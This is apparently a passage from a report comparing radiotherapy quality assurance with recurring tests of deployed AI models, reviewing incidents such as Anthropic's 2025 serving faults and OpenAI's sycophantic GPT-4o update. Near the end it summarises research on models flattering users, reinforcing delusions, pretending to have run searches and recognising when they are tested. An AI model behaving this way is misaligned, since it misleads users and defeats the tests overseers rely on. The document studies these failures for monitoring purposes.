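The researchers made 48 such comparisons for the head and neck, and seven had a p-value below 0.05. Chance alone would produce two or three such results, so some of the small changes may not be real. RaySearch had retrained its models for eight existing structures. The jawbone was not among them, yet its outline improved on all three measures. A department that retested only the structures on the manufacturer's list would have missed this change.

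The averages also hid a serious failure. In one chest patient, the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. If 17 patients score 0.90 and one scores zero, the average is still 0.85, which could look ordinary. In a breast patient, the software outlined a shoulder as the right breast. Barati and colleagues recommend reporting such failures separately from the averages. A small test set will often contain none of them. If a failure affects one patient in 50, a set of 18 has only about a 30% chance of including a case.

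Some of the apparent decline in the spinal cord score came from the hospital's reference outlines rather than a fault in the software. The outlines labeled "spinal cord" actually follow the spinal canal, the wider channel around the cord, so the software's outline of the cord scored lower against them.

A better Dice score did not guarantee that an outline was safe. The score for the esophagus in chest patients rose from 0.77 to 0.79, but the software often made the outline too short. When the researchers recalculated the dose, the average dose to the esophagus typically differed between the software's outline and the doctor's by about 1% of the prescription, but by up to about 46% in a few patients.

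The hospital continued to accept the head-and-neck, chest and pelvic models, and approved the abdominal ones after testing them on 20 new scans. It rejected the breast models in both the old version and the new one, where their average Dice was 0.66. Experts made these decisions by judgment because there is no agreed passing score for each organ. In this respect the software resembles a general-purpose model more than a linac, which has published tolerances.

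### Six months of corrections in Eindhoven

*Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven tracked the software on new patients instead. Starting on August 28, 2024, the hospital's system saved each set of outlines twice, as the software drew it and as the doctor approved it, to show how much the staff had corrected. Six months of ordinary work produced 545 pairs of files containing 3,093 outlines.

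The researchers plotted four measures for each organ on control charts: the Dice coefficient, the distance between the outlines, a version of Dice that ignores surface differences of up to 3 mm, and the length of outline that staff had redrawn. They first set the control limits at the usual three standard deviations from the average, then narrowed them to two to catch smaller changes. The data seldom followed a normal distribution because many outlines needed no correction and scored exactly 1. When the data were not normal, the researchers used the median as the center line and the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles as the limits.

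Three rules triggered an alarm:

- **Outlier:** at least three of the four measures fall outside their limits.
- **Shift:** nine readings in a row fall on the same side of the center line, with a margin of 0.5%, on at least one measure.
- **Drift:** six readings in a row rise, or six in a row fall, on at least one measure.

The system flagged 93 outliers, or 3.0% of the outlines. Staff had made unusually large corrections in 88 and unusually small ones in five. The researchers reviewed all 93 and attributed 12 to human error. They also found patients with unusual anatomy, such as fluid in the lungs or gas-filled bowel nearby. However, the 3.0% is not a failure rate. The researchers calculated the limits from the same routine data, so about 4.6% of readings on each measure would fall outside them even if the software worked perfectly.

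The system also reported 16 shifts and one drift. In a stable process, any nine readings have a 1 in 256 chance of all falling on the same side of the median, so thousands of readings will produce some false alarms. Twelve of the shifts were temporary, and the drift, in the brainstem, had no lasting effect on the average. The other four shifts concerned the humerus, the upper arm bone, and came after the hospital upgraded RayStation from version 12A to 2024B. The average for the humerus moved outside the control limits, and van Acht and colleagues considered the decline clinically significant.

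Staff noticed the problem with the humerus at about the same time, which supports the alarm but also means the charts did not clearly give an earlier warning than staff did. Barati and colleagues list the head of the humerus among the structures that RaySearch retrained for version 2024A, so the retraining may have caused the shift in Eindhoven. Testing the new version on stored scans before the upgrade might have revealed the shift before it affected any patient's outlines.

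The amount of correction depends on the staff as well as the software, so it is an ambiguous measure of performance. De Biase and colleagues point out that more correction may mean the model has worsened, while less may mean staff have begun to trust it too much. In Eindhoven, staff generally corrected the outlines less in routine use than during commissioning, although the differences were not statistically significant. Van Acht and colleagues think staff probably took extra care during commissioning. The hospital had also told them not to spend long on corrections that would not affect treatment.

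If the software became worse while the staff became less careful, the two changes could cancel out and leave the chart flat. Doolan's *Detecting Automation Bias* describes a department that compared editing in routine use with editing at commissioning, and showed its radiographers the interim results to discourage them from accepting the software's work uncritically. Tests on stored scans, as in Houston, avoid the problem because the reference outlines stay the same however careful the staff are. But these tests can't show how the software handles current patients, so a department needs to monitor editing as well.

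Van Acht and colleagues did not measure how many real faults their system misses or how often it raises false alarms. They set limits for any organ with more than ten outlines, although they cite research that recommends 300 readings. They argue that manufacturers should supply such monitoring, because designing and maintaining it takes hospitals a great deal of time. RaySearch gave van Acht a research grant, and the Houston team included a RaySearch employee.

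### How many departments run routine checks

The only survey figure for routine checks dates from early 2020. *Machine learning applications in radiation oncology* (Brouwer, Dinkla and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of medical physicists, mainly in Europe, who were using AI or preparing to. Of the about 80 who answered the questions on monitoring, only 15% said they did regular quality assurance on their AI tools, and most of those were still developing the tests. Another 41% monitored manual corrections, and 39% did no regular quality assurance. People still checked the output in 86% of cases.

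Only two respondents mentioned constancy or end-to-end testing. Another ran a check every six months against a separate database. The percentages are rough because there were so few answers. Physicists with an interest in AI may also have been more likely to reply.

No later survey seems to have repeated the question. *Contouring in transition* (Vorbach, Putz and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 163 radiotherapy professionals in German-speaking countries in summer 2024. About two thirds used AI outlining routinely, and 60% wanted guidelines from their professional societies. The British guidance appeared that November. In spring 2026, the American society's task force was still preparing its recommendations on monitoring, and ASTROnews noted that small practices often lack the staff to validate these tools themselves.

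### Monthly exams for chatbots

According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Gupta and other radiology researchers gave four early chatbots the same 172 multiple-choice questions from a training exam every month from November 2023 to January 2024.

| Model | November 2023 | December 2023 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Google Bard | 76% | 70% | 74% |
| Claude | 70% | 72% | 73% |
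| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 58% | 62% |

AuntMinnie reported that accuracy fell over time, but Claude's rose slightly. GPT-4's fall of 8 points is less than two standard errors if the monthly results are independent, so chance could explain it. GPT-3.5's fall of 13 points in a month is harder to attribute to chance, though it is the largest change among several comparisons and the score partly recovered in January. Gupta and colleagues also counted every answer that changed between months, whether or not it had been correct. This count needs a null test, as does the drift statistic of Abbas and colleagues.

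Later studies have used newer models but have not produced a longer record. *Large language models in radiology exams* (Atlanoğlu and Gedik, 2026) gave 100 questions to ChatGPT-5, Grok-4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tested their consistency after a week. Gemini was the most accurate, at 90%. Claude was more consistent than ChatGPT or Grok, with a kappa of 0.87, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A one-week gap is useful for measuring noise but too short to reveal much about drift.

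Researchers also cannot build a long-term record by combining published exam scores. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a 2026 review, warns against comparing percentages across studies because the questions, model versions and dates differ. *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance* is an exception because it used the same exam set as an earlier study. ChatGPT-4o answered 69.8% of 106 questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for its predecessor.

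Clinics mostly use language models for other work. ASTROnews describes tools that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. It also cites an estimate that more than 40% of US physicians daily use OpenEvidence, which answers questions from the medical literature. A radiology exam would not reveal that a note-writing tool had started leaving out allergies. Harada's panel of questions and the commissioning plans from radiotherapy specialists come closer to what these clinics need, but they are still proposals or short trials.

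### Why outlining is easier to test

RayStation's software outlines up to 70 known structures on a scan, so a few dozen scans can represent much of its ordinary work, though not every unusual patient. A general-purpose assistant accepts requests on any subject, so a panel of a few hundred questions covers very little of its use.

Each outline also has a reference answer, which the department already produces when a doctor approves the treatment. Doctors disagree about where some organs end, but a constancy test can use an inexact reference as long as it stays the same. Some tests of an assistant, such as exam questions and requests it must refuse, also have clear reference answers, but most of what people ask an assistant has no clear reference answer.

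A computer can score an outline with a fixed formula, so the department does not need an AI judge that might itself change. The department can also recalculate the dose, as Barati and colleagues did, to estimate how an error would affect the patient. Nobody has a similar calculation for estimating the effect of a change in an assistant's refusal rate.

The largest practical difference between radiotherapy software and AI assistants or agents is that a clinician reviews every outline before treatment. This review protects patients while the department investigates a possible fault, and it supplies thousands of corrected outlines with little extra work. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar subject usually can't correct the answer, and an agent may act before anyone has read its output.

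Note-writing tools come closest to having this advantage, because a doctor is supposed to review each draft. A hospital could save the draft and the signed note, as Eindhoven saves its outlines, and chart how much the doctor changed. But the number of changed words would be a poor measure of danger, because correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg removes one character, while improving the style of a paragraph may change dozens of words. The hospital would need to count corrections to doses, diagnoses and allergies separately.

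## Whether recurring checks would have caught known failures

Few failures of deployed AI models have a public record detailed enough to compare with a testing schedule. Most of these records are accounts that companies published after users complained, so they leave out faults that nobody noticed or disclosed. At Fireworks, one of the hosts that Chauvin and colleagues tracked, each endpoint had about 2.2 suspected changes a year, and outsiders don't know whether any of them made the service worse.

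Most of the documented cases are quality failures, in which a product gave worse answers or wrote worse code. Two involve safety, because a user who trusted the answers could have come to harm. None of the company accounts describes a fall in refusals of dangerous requests, which most of the panels in the illustrative schedule measure.

A test for a fault is easy to design once the cause is known, so it is fairer to ask whether the existing schedule, with no test added for that fault, would have caught it.

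### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

In one failure, which began on August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. The share rose after engineers made a routine change on August 29 to how the service spreads requests across servers. It peaked at 16% in the worst hour of August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once a request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation usually did too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted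 while using the programming tool. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the problem began, and finished rolling out the fix on September 18.

The daily panel would probably have missed the misrouting, at least until the end of August. It measures refusals, which the misrouting may not have affected. Even if the panel had scored correctness, its score would have dropped only 0.8 points with every misrouted answer wrong, and the tolerance is 5 points. The drop would have exceeded the tolerance only if the panel had run near the worst hour, when misrouting peaked at 16%, and about a third of the misrouted answers had turned from right to wrong.

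Checking the routing directly would have been far more sensitive. A tester who sent 200 requests a day, each in a separate conversation, and recorded which servers answered would have had an 80% chance of finding at least one misrouted request on the first day and a 96% chance within two days. Anthropic could also have counted the short requests that reached the long-text servers, since the correct number was presumably close to zero. Either would be a pass-or-fail check, like the test of a linac's door interlock.

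The same check would have worked less well for customers who used Claude through other companies. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%, so a test of 200 requests would have had about a 30% chance of including a misrouted one. On Google's service, the share stayed below 0.0004%, so a test of that size would almost certainly have found nothing.

A separate fault began on August 25, when Anthropic installed a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. The software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in an answer. Some users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some of the code the models wrote contained obvious errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic has not published the share of answers affected. If it was one in 1,000,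 a daily panel of 400 requests would have had about a one in three chance each day of including an affected answer. A program that scans all live answers for out-of-place characters would not depend on whether a sample included one. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to the checks it runs when it installs new software.

The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chips. Before Claude picks a token, the serving software ranks the candidates by probability, and it used an approximate method to save time. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the approximate ranking, which returned completely wrong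 results for some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, dates this fault from August 26 to September 5 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic later found signs of it in Opus 3 and reversed the change there on September 12. Log-probability tracking might have missed the error because it occurred after the model had calculated the probabilities. A direct test would have compared the approximate ranking with an exact one at many batch sizes. A programmer quoted by InfoQ criticized Anthropic for apparently having no such unit test (a small automatic test of a single component). Anthropic switched to exact ranking, which prevents the fault.

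Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting. One reason, according to McAllister, is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right. This matters for any panel, and a tester could also record how much work each answer took. The three faults had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look contradictory. Privacy rules also slowed the search, because engineers could not freely read conversations that users had not reported. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, highlighted this difficulty in his comments on the postmortem.

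Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, better tools for investigating complaints, and continuous quality tests on its live systems. The live tests would have helped most with the misrouting, because a test on a separate server would not have passed through the faulty router.

### Anthropic's product changes of 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so a customer who tested the models through it would have found nothing wrong.

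On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes worked so long that the program appeared frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium, and it notified users of the change within the program. Many users disliked the result, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. An extra test would have added little, since the company had already measured the loss and accepted it. But it had not set a tolerance in advance for how much quality it could trade for speed.

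A change on March 26 was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the fault on April 10.

The faulty code had passed human and AI code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also hid the symptoms, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. The illustrative schedule would probably have missed the fault too, because its panels consist of questions with scored replies and it does not require any sample task to sit idle for an hour. Catching the fault would have required a test that starts a task, leaves it idle, then resumes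 it and continues for several turns.

A control chart of running costs might have given an earlier warning, because each deletion also forced the service to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. Anthropic believes this reprocessing is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or their margins of error. With enough evaluations, one would show a drop by chance,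 but chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop.

An independent daily test would not have detected a 3% drop in those four days. Marginlab, a public tracker, gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change has to reach about 13.8% to be statistically significant on 50 tasks, 4.8% on 350 and 2.3% on 1,400. Over four days, or 200 tasks, the threshold would be about 7%. The tracker also records running time and the number of tool calls, which could show whether a model is taking more attempts to solve the same tasks.

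Anthropic could have run a much larger comparison before release, but that alone would not have been enough. Its first evaluations showed no loss, and more questions of the same kind might have shown none either. Detecting the effect of the prompt change required a wider range of tasks, which belongs in the monthly or yearly panel rather than the daily one.

Users reported the decline well before Anthropic explained it. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." But complaints are also a noisy measurement. One user's detailed analysis pointed to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from the screen. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied on the forum Hacker News that the change affected only the display. A test with the display on and off could have checked that claim.

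Complaints can also reveal an incomplete repair. InfoQ (2026) describes a user's report that an instruction to be brief was still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. The schedule's daily configuration check would have shown whether the instruction was still there.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to measure the effect of each line. It will gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, and have more of its staff use the same version as the public. Most of these measures are triggered by events rather than run on a regular schedule.

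### The Therac-25 overdoses

The compiler fault appeared only with certain batch sizes, and the deletion fault appeared only after an idle hour. Radiotherapy's best-known software failure also depended on particular operating conditions. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a linac called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing at least three of them. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

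The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or x-rays. X-ray treatment required an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because the target and filter in its path absorbed most of it. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The previous model had independent hardware interlocks to block the beam if the setup was wrong, but the Therac-25 relied largely on software for this.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for x-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected the entry within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software registered only part of the correction, leaving the beam at x-ray strength with the turntable in the position for electrons. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 centigray instead of 180.

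The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital resumed treatment. Three weeks after the first accident, the machine overdosed another patient. The hospital's physicist and the operator then reproduced the fault by practicing until they could edit the entry fast enough.

The morning output check and the monthly and annual beam measurements would have passed throughout, because someone who enters the standard settings correctly never triggers the fault. A test that included corrections to the settings would also have missed the fault if the tester typed slowly.

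An accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had another cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and on that pass the software skipped its check of the turntable. If a therapist had deliberately put the turntable in the wrong position every morning to test that check, each test would have had a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the fault, and 250 mornings of testing would have had only a 62% chance of revealing it.

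A hardware interlock offered much better protection than more frequent testing. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault in its software, but its interlocks shut off the beam and blew fuses, so the fault did not injure patients. This supports Task Group 100's preference for interlocks over tests. That preference was also a reason to remove the pharmacy agent's permission to delete records.

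After each software change, providers could test more conditions than a fixed panel does by varying idle time, batch size, conversation length and the order of a user's actions. They would still miss any condition they had not thought of, as the Therac-25's manufacturer did with operators who typed quickly.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new version was too eager to please, flattering users, confirming their doubts, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health. The company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

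The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Testing each change alone could not have shown this combined effect.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual evaluations and offered the model to a small number of users. The evaluations looked good and the users liked the model. But people tend to like agreeable answers, and the trial counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had also rewarded. The trial therefore could not reliably detect that training had made the model too agreeable, just as a monthly linac check cannot reliably detect a fault in the daily check's detector if it uses the same one.

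Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the numbers were favorable, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts' concern had no action level attached, so nobody had to delay the release and investigate.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured it. In failure mode and effects analysis, this would be an identified failure mode with no test. The illustrative schedule does not measure flattery either. Its panels count refusals, and Abbas and colleagues' drift statistic would record no change if both versions of the model answered the question. The expert reading might have caught the problem if it included personal advice.

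A suitable panel would consist of prompts in which a user describes a bad plan or a false belief, and the score would be how often the model agrees. OpenAI could have run it on the old and new versions before release and found the change without exposing any user to it.

A daily test would have helped less, because OpenAI reacted quickly. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and recognized the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Running the panel on the first day could have brought the decision forward by perhaps two days.

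OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavior problems even when its metrics look good, and to announce small updates, because it had not announced this one in advance.

### Retests by outside researchers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made it widely known that a model can change while people are using it. The paper compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. Kaplan reports disagreement rates of only 2.8% and 7.0% when the same version was asked again, so the fall was much larger than the noise.

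Critics disputed whether GPT-4 had become less able. The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that a model could fail that test by calling every number composite. They also objected to the programming test, which marked correct code as a failure if the model had put formatting marks around it. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers. If half the numbers are prime, a score of 51% is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

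Either way, GPT-4's behavior had changed. The added formatting would have harmed a business whose software ran the code automatically as much as a real error would have.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested a behavior with clearer safety implications. In 14 conversations of 20 turns each, another AI model played a trusting user who was drifting into mania, a conspiracy theory or something similar. Graders looked for harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the total per turn.

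A test of ChatGPT-5 in early October 2025, adapted from the benchmark Spiral-Bench, used the same 14 opening prompts that Spiral-Bench had run on the model in mid-August. Harmful behavior was roughly ten times as common as helpful behavior in August, but helpful behavior was more common by a similar factor in October. Both tests used an alias that pointed to whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time.

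The size of the reversal is uncertain because there were only 14 conversations at each date and no null test. GPT-4o provides a partial control. Its results stayed roughly the same between the two dates, so it is less likely that a change in the test procedure explains the reversal.

The change was also an improvement. If a tester had recorded a baseline in August, a constancy test would have passed while ChatGPT-5 kept reinforcing delusions and failed once it stopped. Only a test with an absolute standard, run before or soon after release, could have identified the August behavior as a failure. Monthly repeats would then have shown roughly when the behavior improved.

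Such a panel has to use long conversations in the product people use. In the chat interface, GPT-4o suggested help most often around the fourth turn and less often later, so a panel of single questions would have given too favorable a picture. GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behavior through the API and 7.4 in the chat interface. Testing only the API would have exaggerated the problem for GPT-4o and slightly understated it for ChatGPT-5.

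Frequent tests of the consumer product can reveal changes that its interface does not show. From September 13 to October 12, 2026, Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to rate the effects of 40 presidential actions and 15 possible reforms. The ratings revealed three changes in the services:

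- Claude Sonnet 5 gave different ratings on several days, and on exactly those days it reported that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January.
- Mistral's ratings shifted in the middle of the month, when its interface changed, and did not return to their earlier level.
- Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

Because Vasilyev tested daily, the changes could be dated almost to the day. Two of them were so brief that a monthly test would probably have missed them. None of the changes is known to have harmed anyone. A null test based on same-day runs would have underestimated the noise, because those runs used the same question order and agreed more closely than runs on consecutive days, when the order differed.

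An annual test gives much less information about timing. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. A year later, only one, a dated GPT-4.1 snapshot, was still available in the same way. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was, and the model's overall pattern of bias was significantly different. The two measurements cannot show when or why the results changed. In New York City, employers may rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, so an employer could use an outdated result for months without breaking the rule.

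### The failures side by side

The first six rows of the table are quality failures and the last three involve safety. In most of these cases, the useful test would have been one run after a change or under an unusual condition, and repeating the same questions daily would have added little.

| Case | Layer changed | Share of traffic | Who noticed | Test that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
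| Misrouting, August–September 2025 | Routing | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Users | Continuous count of short requests reaching the long-text servers |
| Corrupted output, August–September 2025 | Serving software | Not published | Users | Automatic scan of live answers for out-of-place characters |
| Compiler fault, August–September 2025 | Serving software | Not published | Users | Comparison with exact ranking at many batch sizes, after every change |
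| Lower default effort, March–April 2026 | Reasoning setting | Claude Code users who kept the default | Anthropic before release, then users | Existing tests, with a tolerance agreed in advance |
| Deleted reasoning, March–April 2026 | Software that manages the conversation | Sessions resumed after an idle hour; number not published | Users | Sample task resumed after an hour, after every change |
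| Brevity instruction, April 2026 | System prompt | Claude Code users on three models; share not published | Users, then Anthropic's broader evaluations | Broad comparison of old and new prompts before release |
| Flattering GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | All GPT-4o use in ChatGPT once the release was complete | Some expert testers, then users and OpenAI | Panel of bad plans and false beliefs before release |
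| ChatGPT-5 and delusions, August–October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Outside researchers | Long conversations scored against an absolute standard at release, then monthly |
| Therac-25, 1985–1987 | Control software, without the earlier hardware interlocks | Six known patients | Patients and hospital staff | Tests of fast corrections and wrong turntable positions; a hardware interlock would have been safer |

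## Where open-ended behavior breaks the comparison

A better-chosen test would have helped with most of these failures. But adding tests cannot remove the basic differences between a linac and a general-purpose model, and each difference limits what a constancy test can show.

### A phantom for conversations

Physicists can check a linac quickly because a few quantities, such as the beam's energy, output, shape and position, largely determine the dose. The planning software can use measurements of some beams to calculate the dose from beams that nobody has measured. If those quantities have not changed, the dose to the next patient has probably not changed either.

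Nobody knows of a similar short list for a model. Even the format of a question can matter. Kaplan cites work by Dickson (2025), who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers twice as often when the question asked for a structured data format. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formally considers models whose behavior depends on some feature that differs between tests and real use, such as a regularity in how testers write their prompts. It shows that no finite set of tests can then identify which kind of model the tester has. The argument establishes that this can happen but does not estimate how often it does.

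A tester cannot rely on one behavior to reveal a change in another, because the drift in Kaplan's experiments was concentrated in a few dispositions. However, Betley and colleagues (2026), whom Kaplan also cites, found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned on unrelated questions. If harmful changes usually spread like this, a panel on a few subjects would catch many of them.

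Water makes a good phantom because it absorbs radiation much as soft tissue does. A phantom for a model would have to stand in for its users, and the closest available material is what users have already written. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this idea at OpenAI:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
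2. The new model wrote the next answer.
3. An AI grader checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the new model's release, the same grader checked real conversations, so that the researchers could compare the forecast with what happened.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the method can tell common failures from rare ones, but individual forecasts were often wrong by a factor of two or more.

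For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates did stay about the same. Among the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast for eight. This result is more relevant than the overall one because a constancy test is meant to find such changes.

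The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test setup and the live service. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the service. A provider that replays conversations should therefore run them through the same software that serves its customers.

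Old conversations also have limits that no setup can correct. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing a case. The method tests a single answer, so it does not show how a user would have reacted. Old conversations cannot contain uses that only a more capable model makes possible. The sample also excluded business customers, the API and conversations with attached files, so a pharmacy would need to build a phantom from its own customers' questions.

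A fixed sample of conversations has one clear advantage over monitoring live traffic. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. Users' requests change from week to week and OpenAI adjusts its system prompts, so either could cause a rise in the live rate. Replaying the same conversations keeps the users' requests constant, so any difference must come from the system or from chance.

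### From a test score to harm

The limits on a linac are based on patient outcomes. To base a tolerance for refusals on harm in the same way, a provider would have to know every term in a product like this one:

expected harm = requests × share that are dangerous × share of those answered × share of answers that lead to harm × average harm

A refusal panel measures only the third term, and only for its own questions. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. If the model refuses 95% of the dangerous requests, it answers five a day, and if it refuses 90%, it answers ten. The harm from the extra five depends on the last two terms.

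Harm may not change in proportion to the score. For someone who asks once, a fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% doubles the chance of an answer, from 5% to 10%. For someone who asks 50 times, the chance rises from 92% to 99.5%, assuming each attempt is independent. The same 5-point fall therefore has a smaller proportional effect for a determined user, who may be more dangerous than a casual one.

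A test score can be a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in use. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing tests of "challenging prompts," which are real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, scores on challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. Challenging prompts are still useful for stress tests because they concentrate on situations in which models fail. But a provider whose panel consists of difficult requests has little reason to assume that a better score means fewer bad answers for ordinary users.

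A provider can build part of the missing chain. Replayed conversations link a test to the frequency of a behavior in use, and OpenAI can check that link after each release. The provider could then investigate what harm the bad answers did by following up a sample of them, along with incident reports and complaints. Such a study would be easiest for a business like the pharmacy, where a wrong dose has a known medical effect, and hardest for the severe, rare harms that worry people most, because there are few or no cases to study.

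A reading outside the control limits is a good reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how much harm the change would do, but it is a weaker reason to shut down a service that thousands of businesses use. Radiotherapy's 5% limit is imprecise, and a provider could likewise set provisional tolerances, write down its reasons and revise the tolerances as evidence comes in.

Radiotherapy physicists can compare faults as different as an output error and a misplaced collimator leaf, because they can express both as changes in dose. AI providers have no common unit for comparing a 3-point fall in refusals with a 3-point rise in flattery, so they have to weigh such changes by judgment.

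### Tests that a model can recognize

A linac delivers the same beam to a tank of water as to a patient, but a language model may behave differently if something in the text shows that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 also reports the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

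A model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, and the figure does not show that the model's behavior changed. The figure also needs a comparison with real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reported that models whose system prompt told them they were talking to real users still gave a probability of 15% to 55% that they were in a test. Results also vary widely between studies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models in its tests very rarely mentioned a test, although the researchers had only limited access to most of the models' reasoning.

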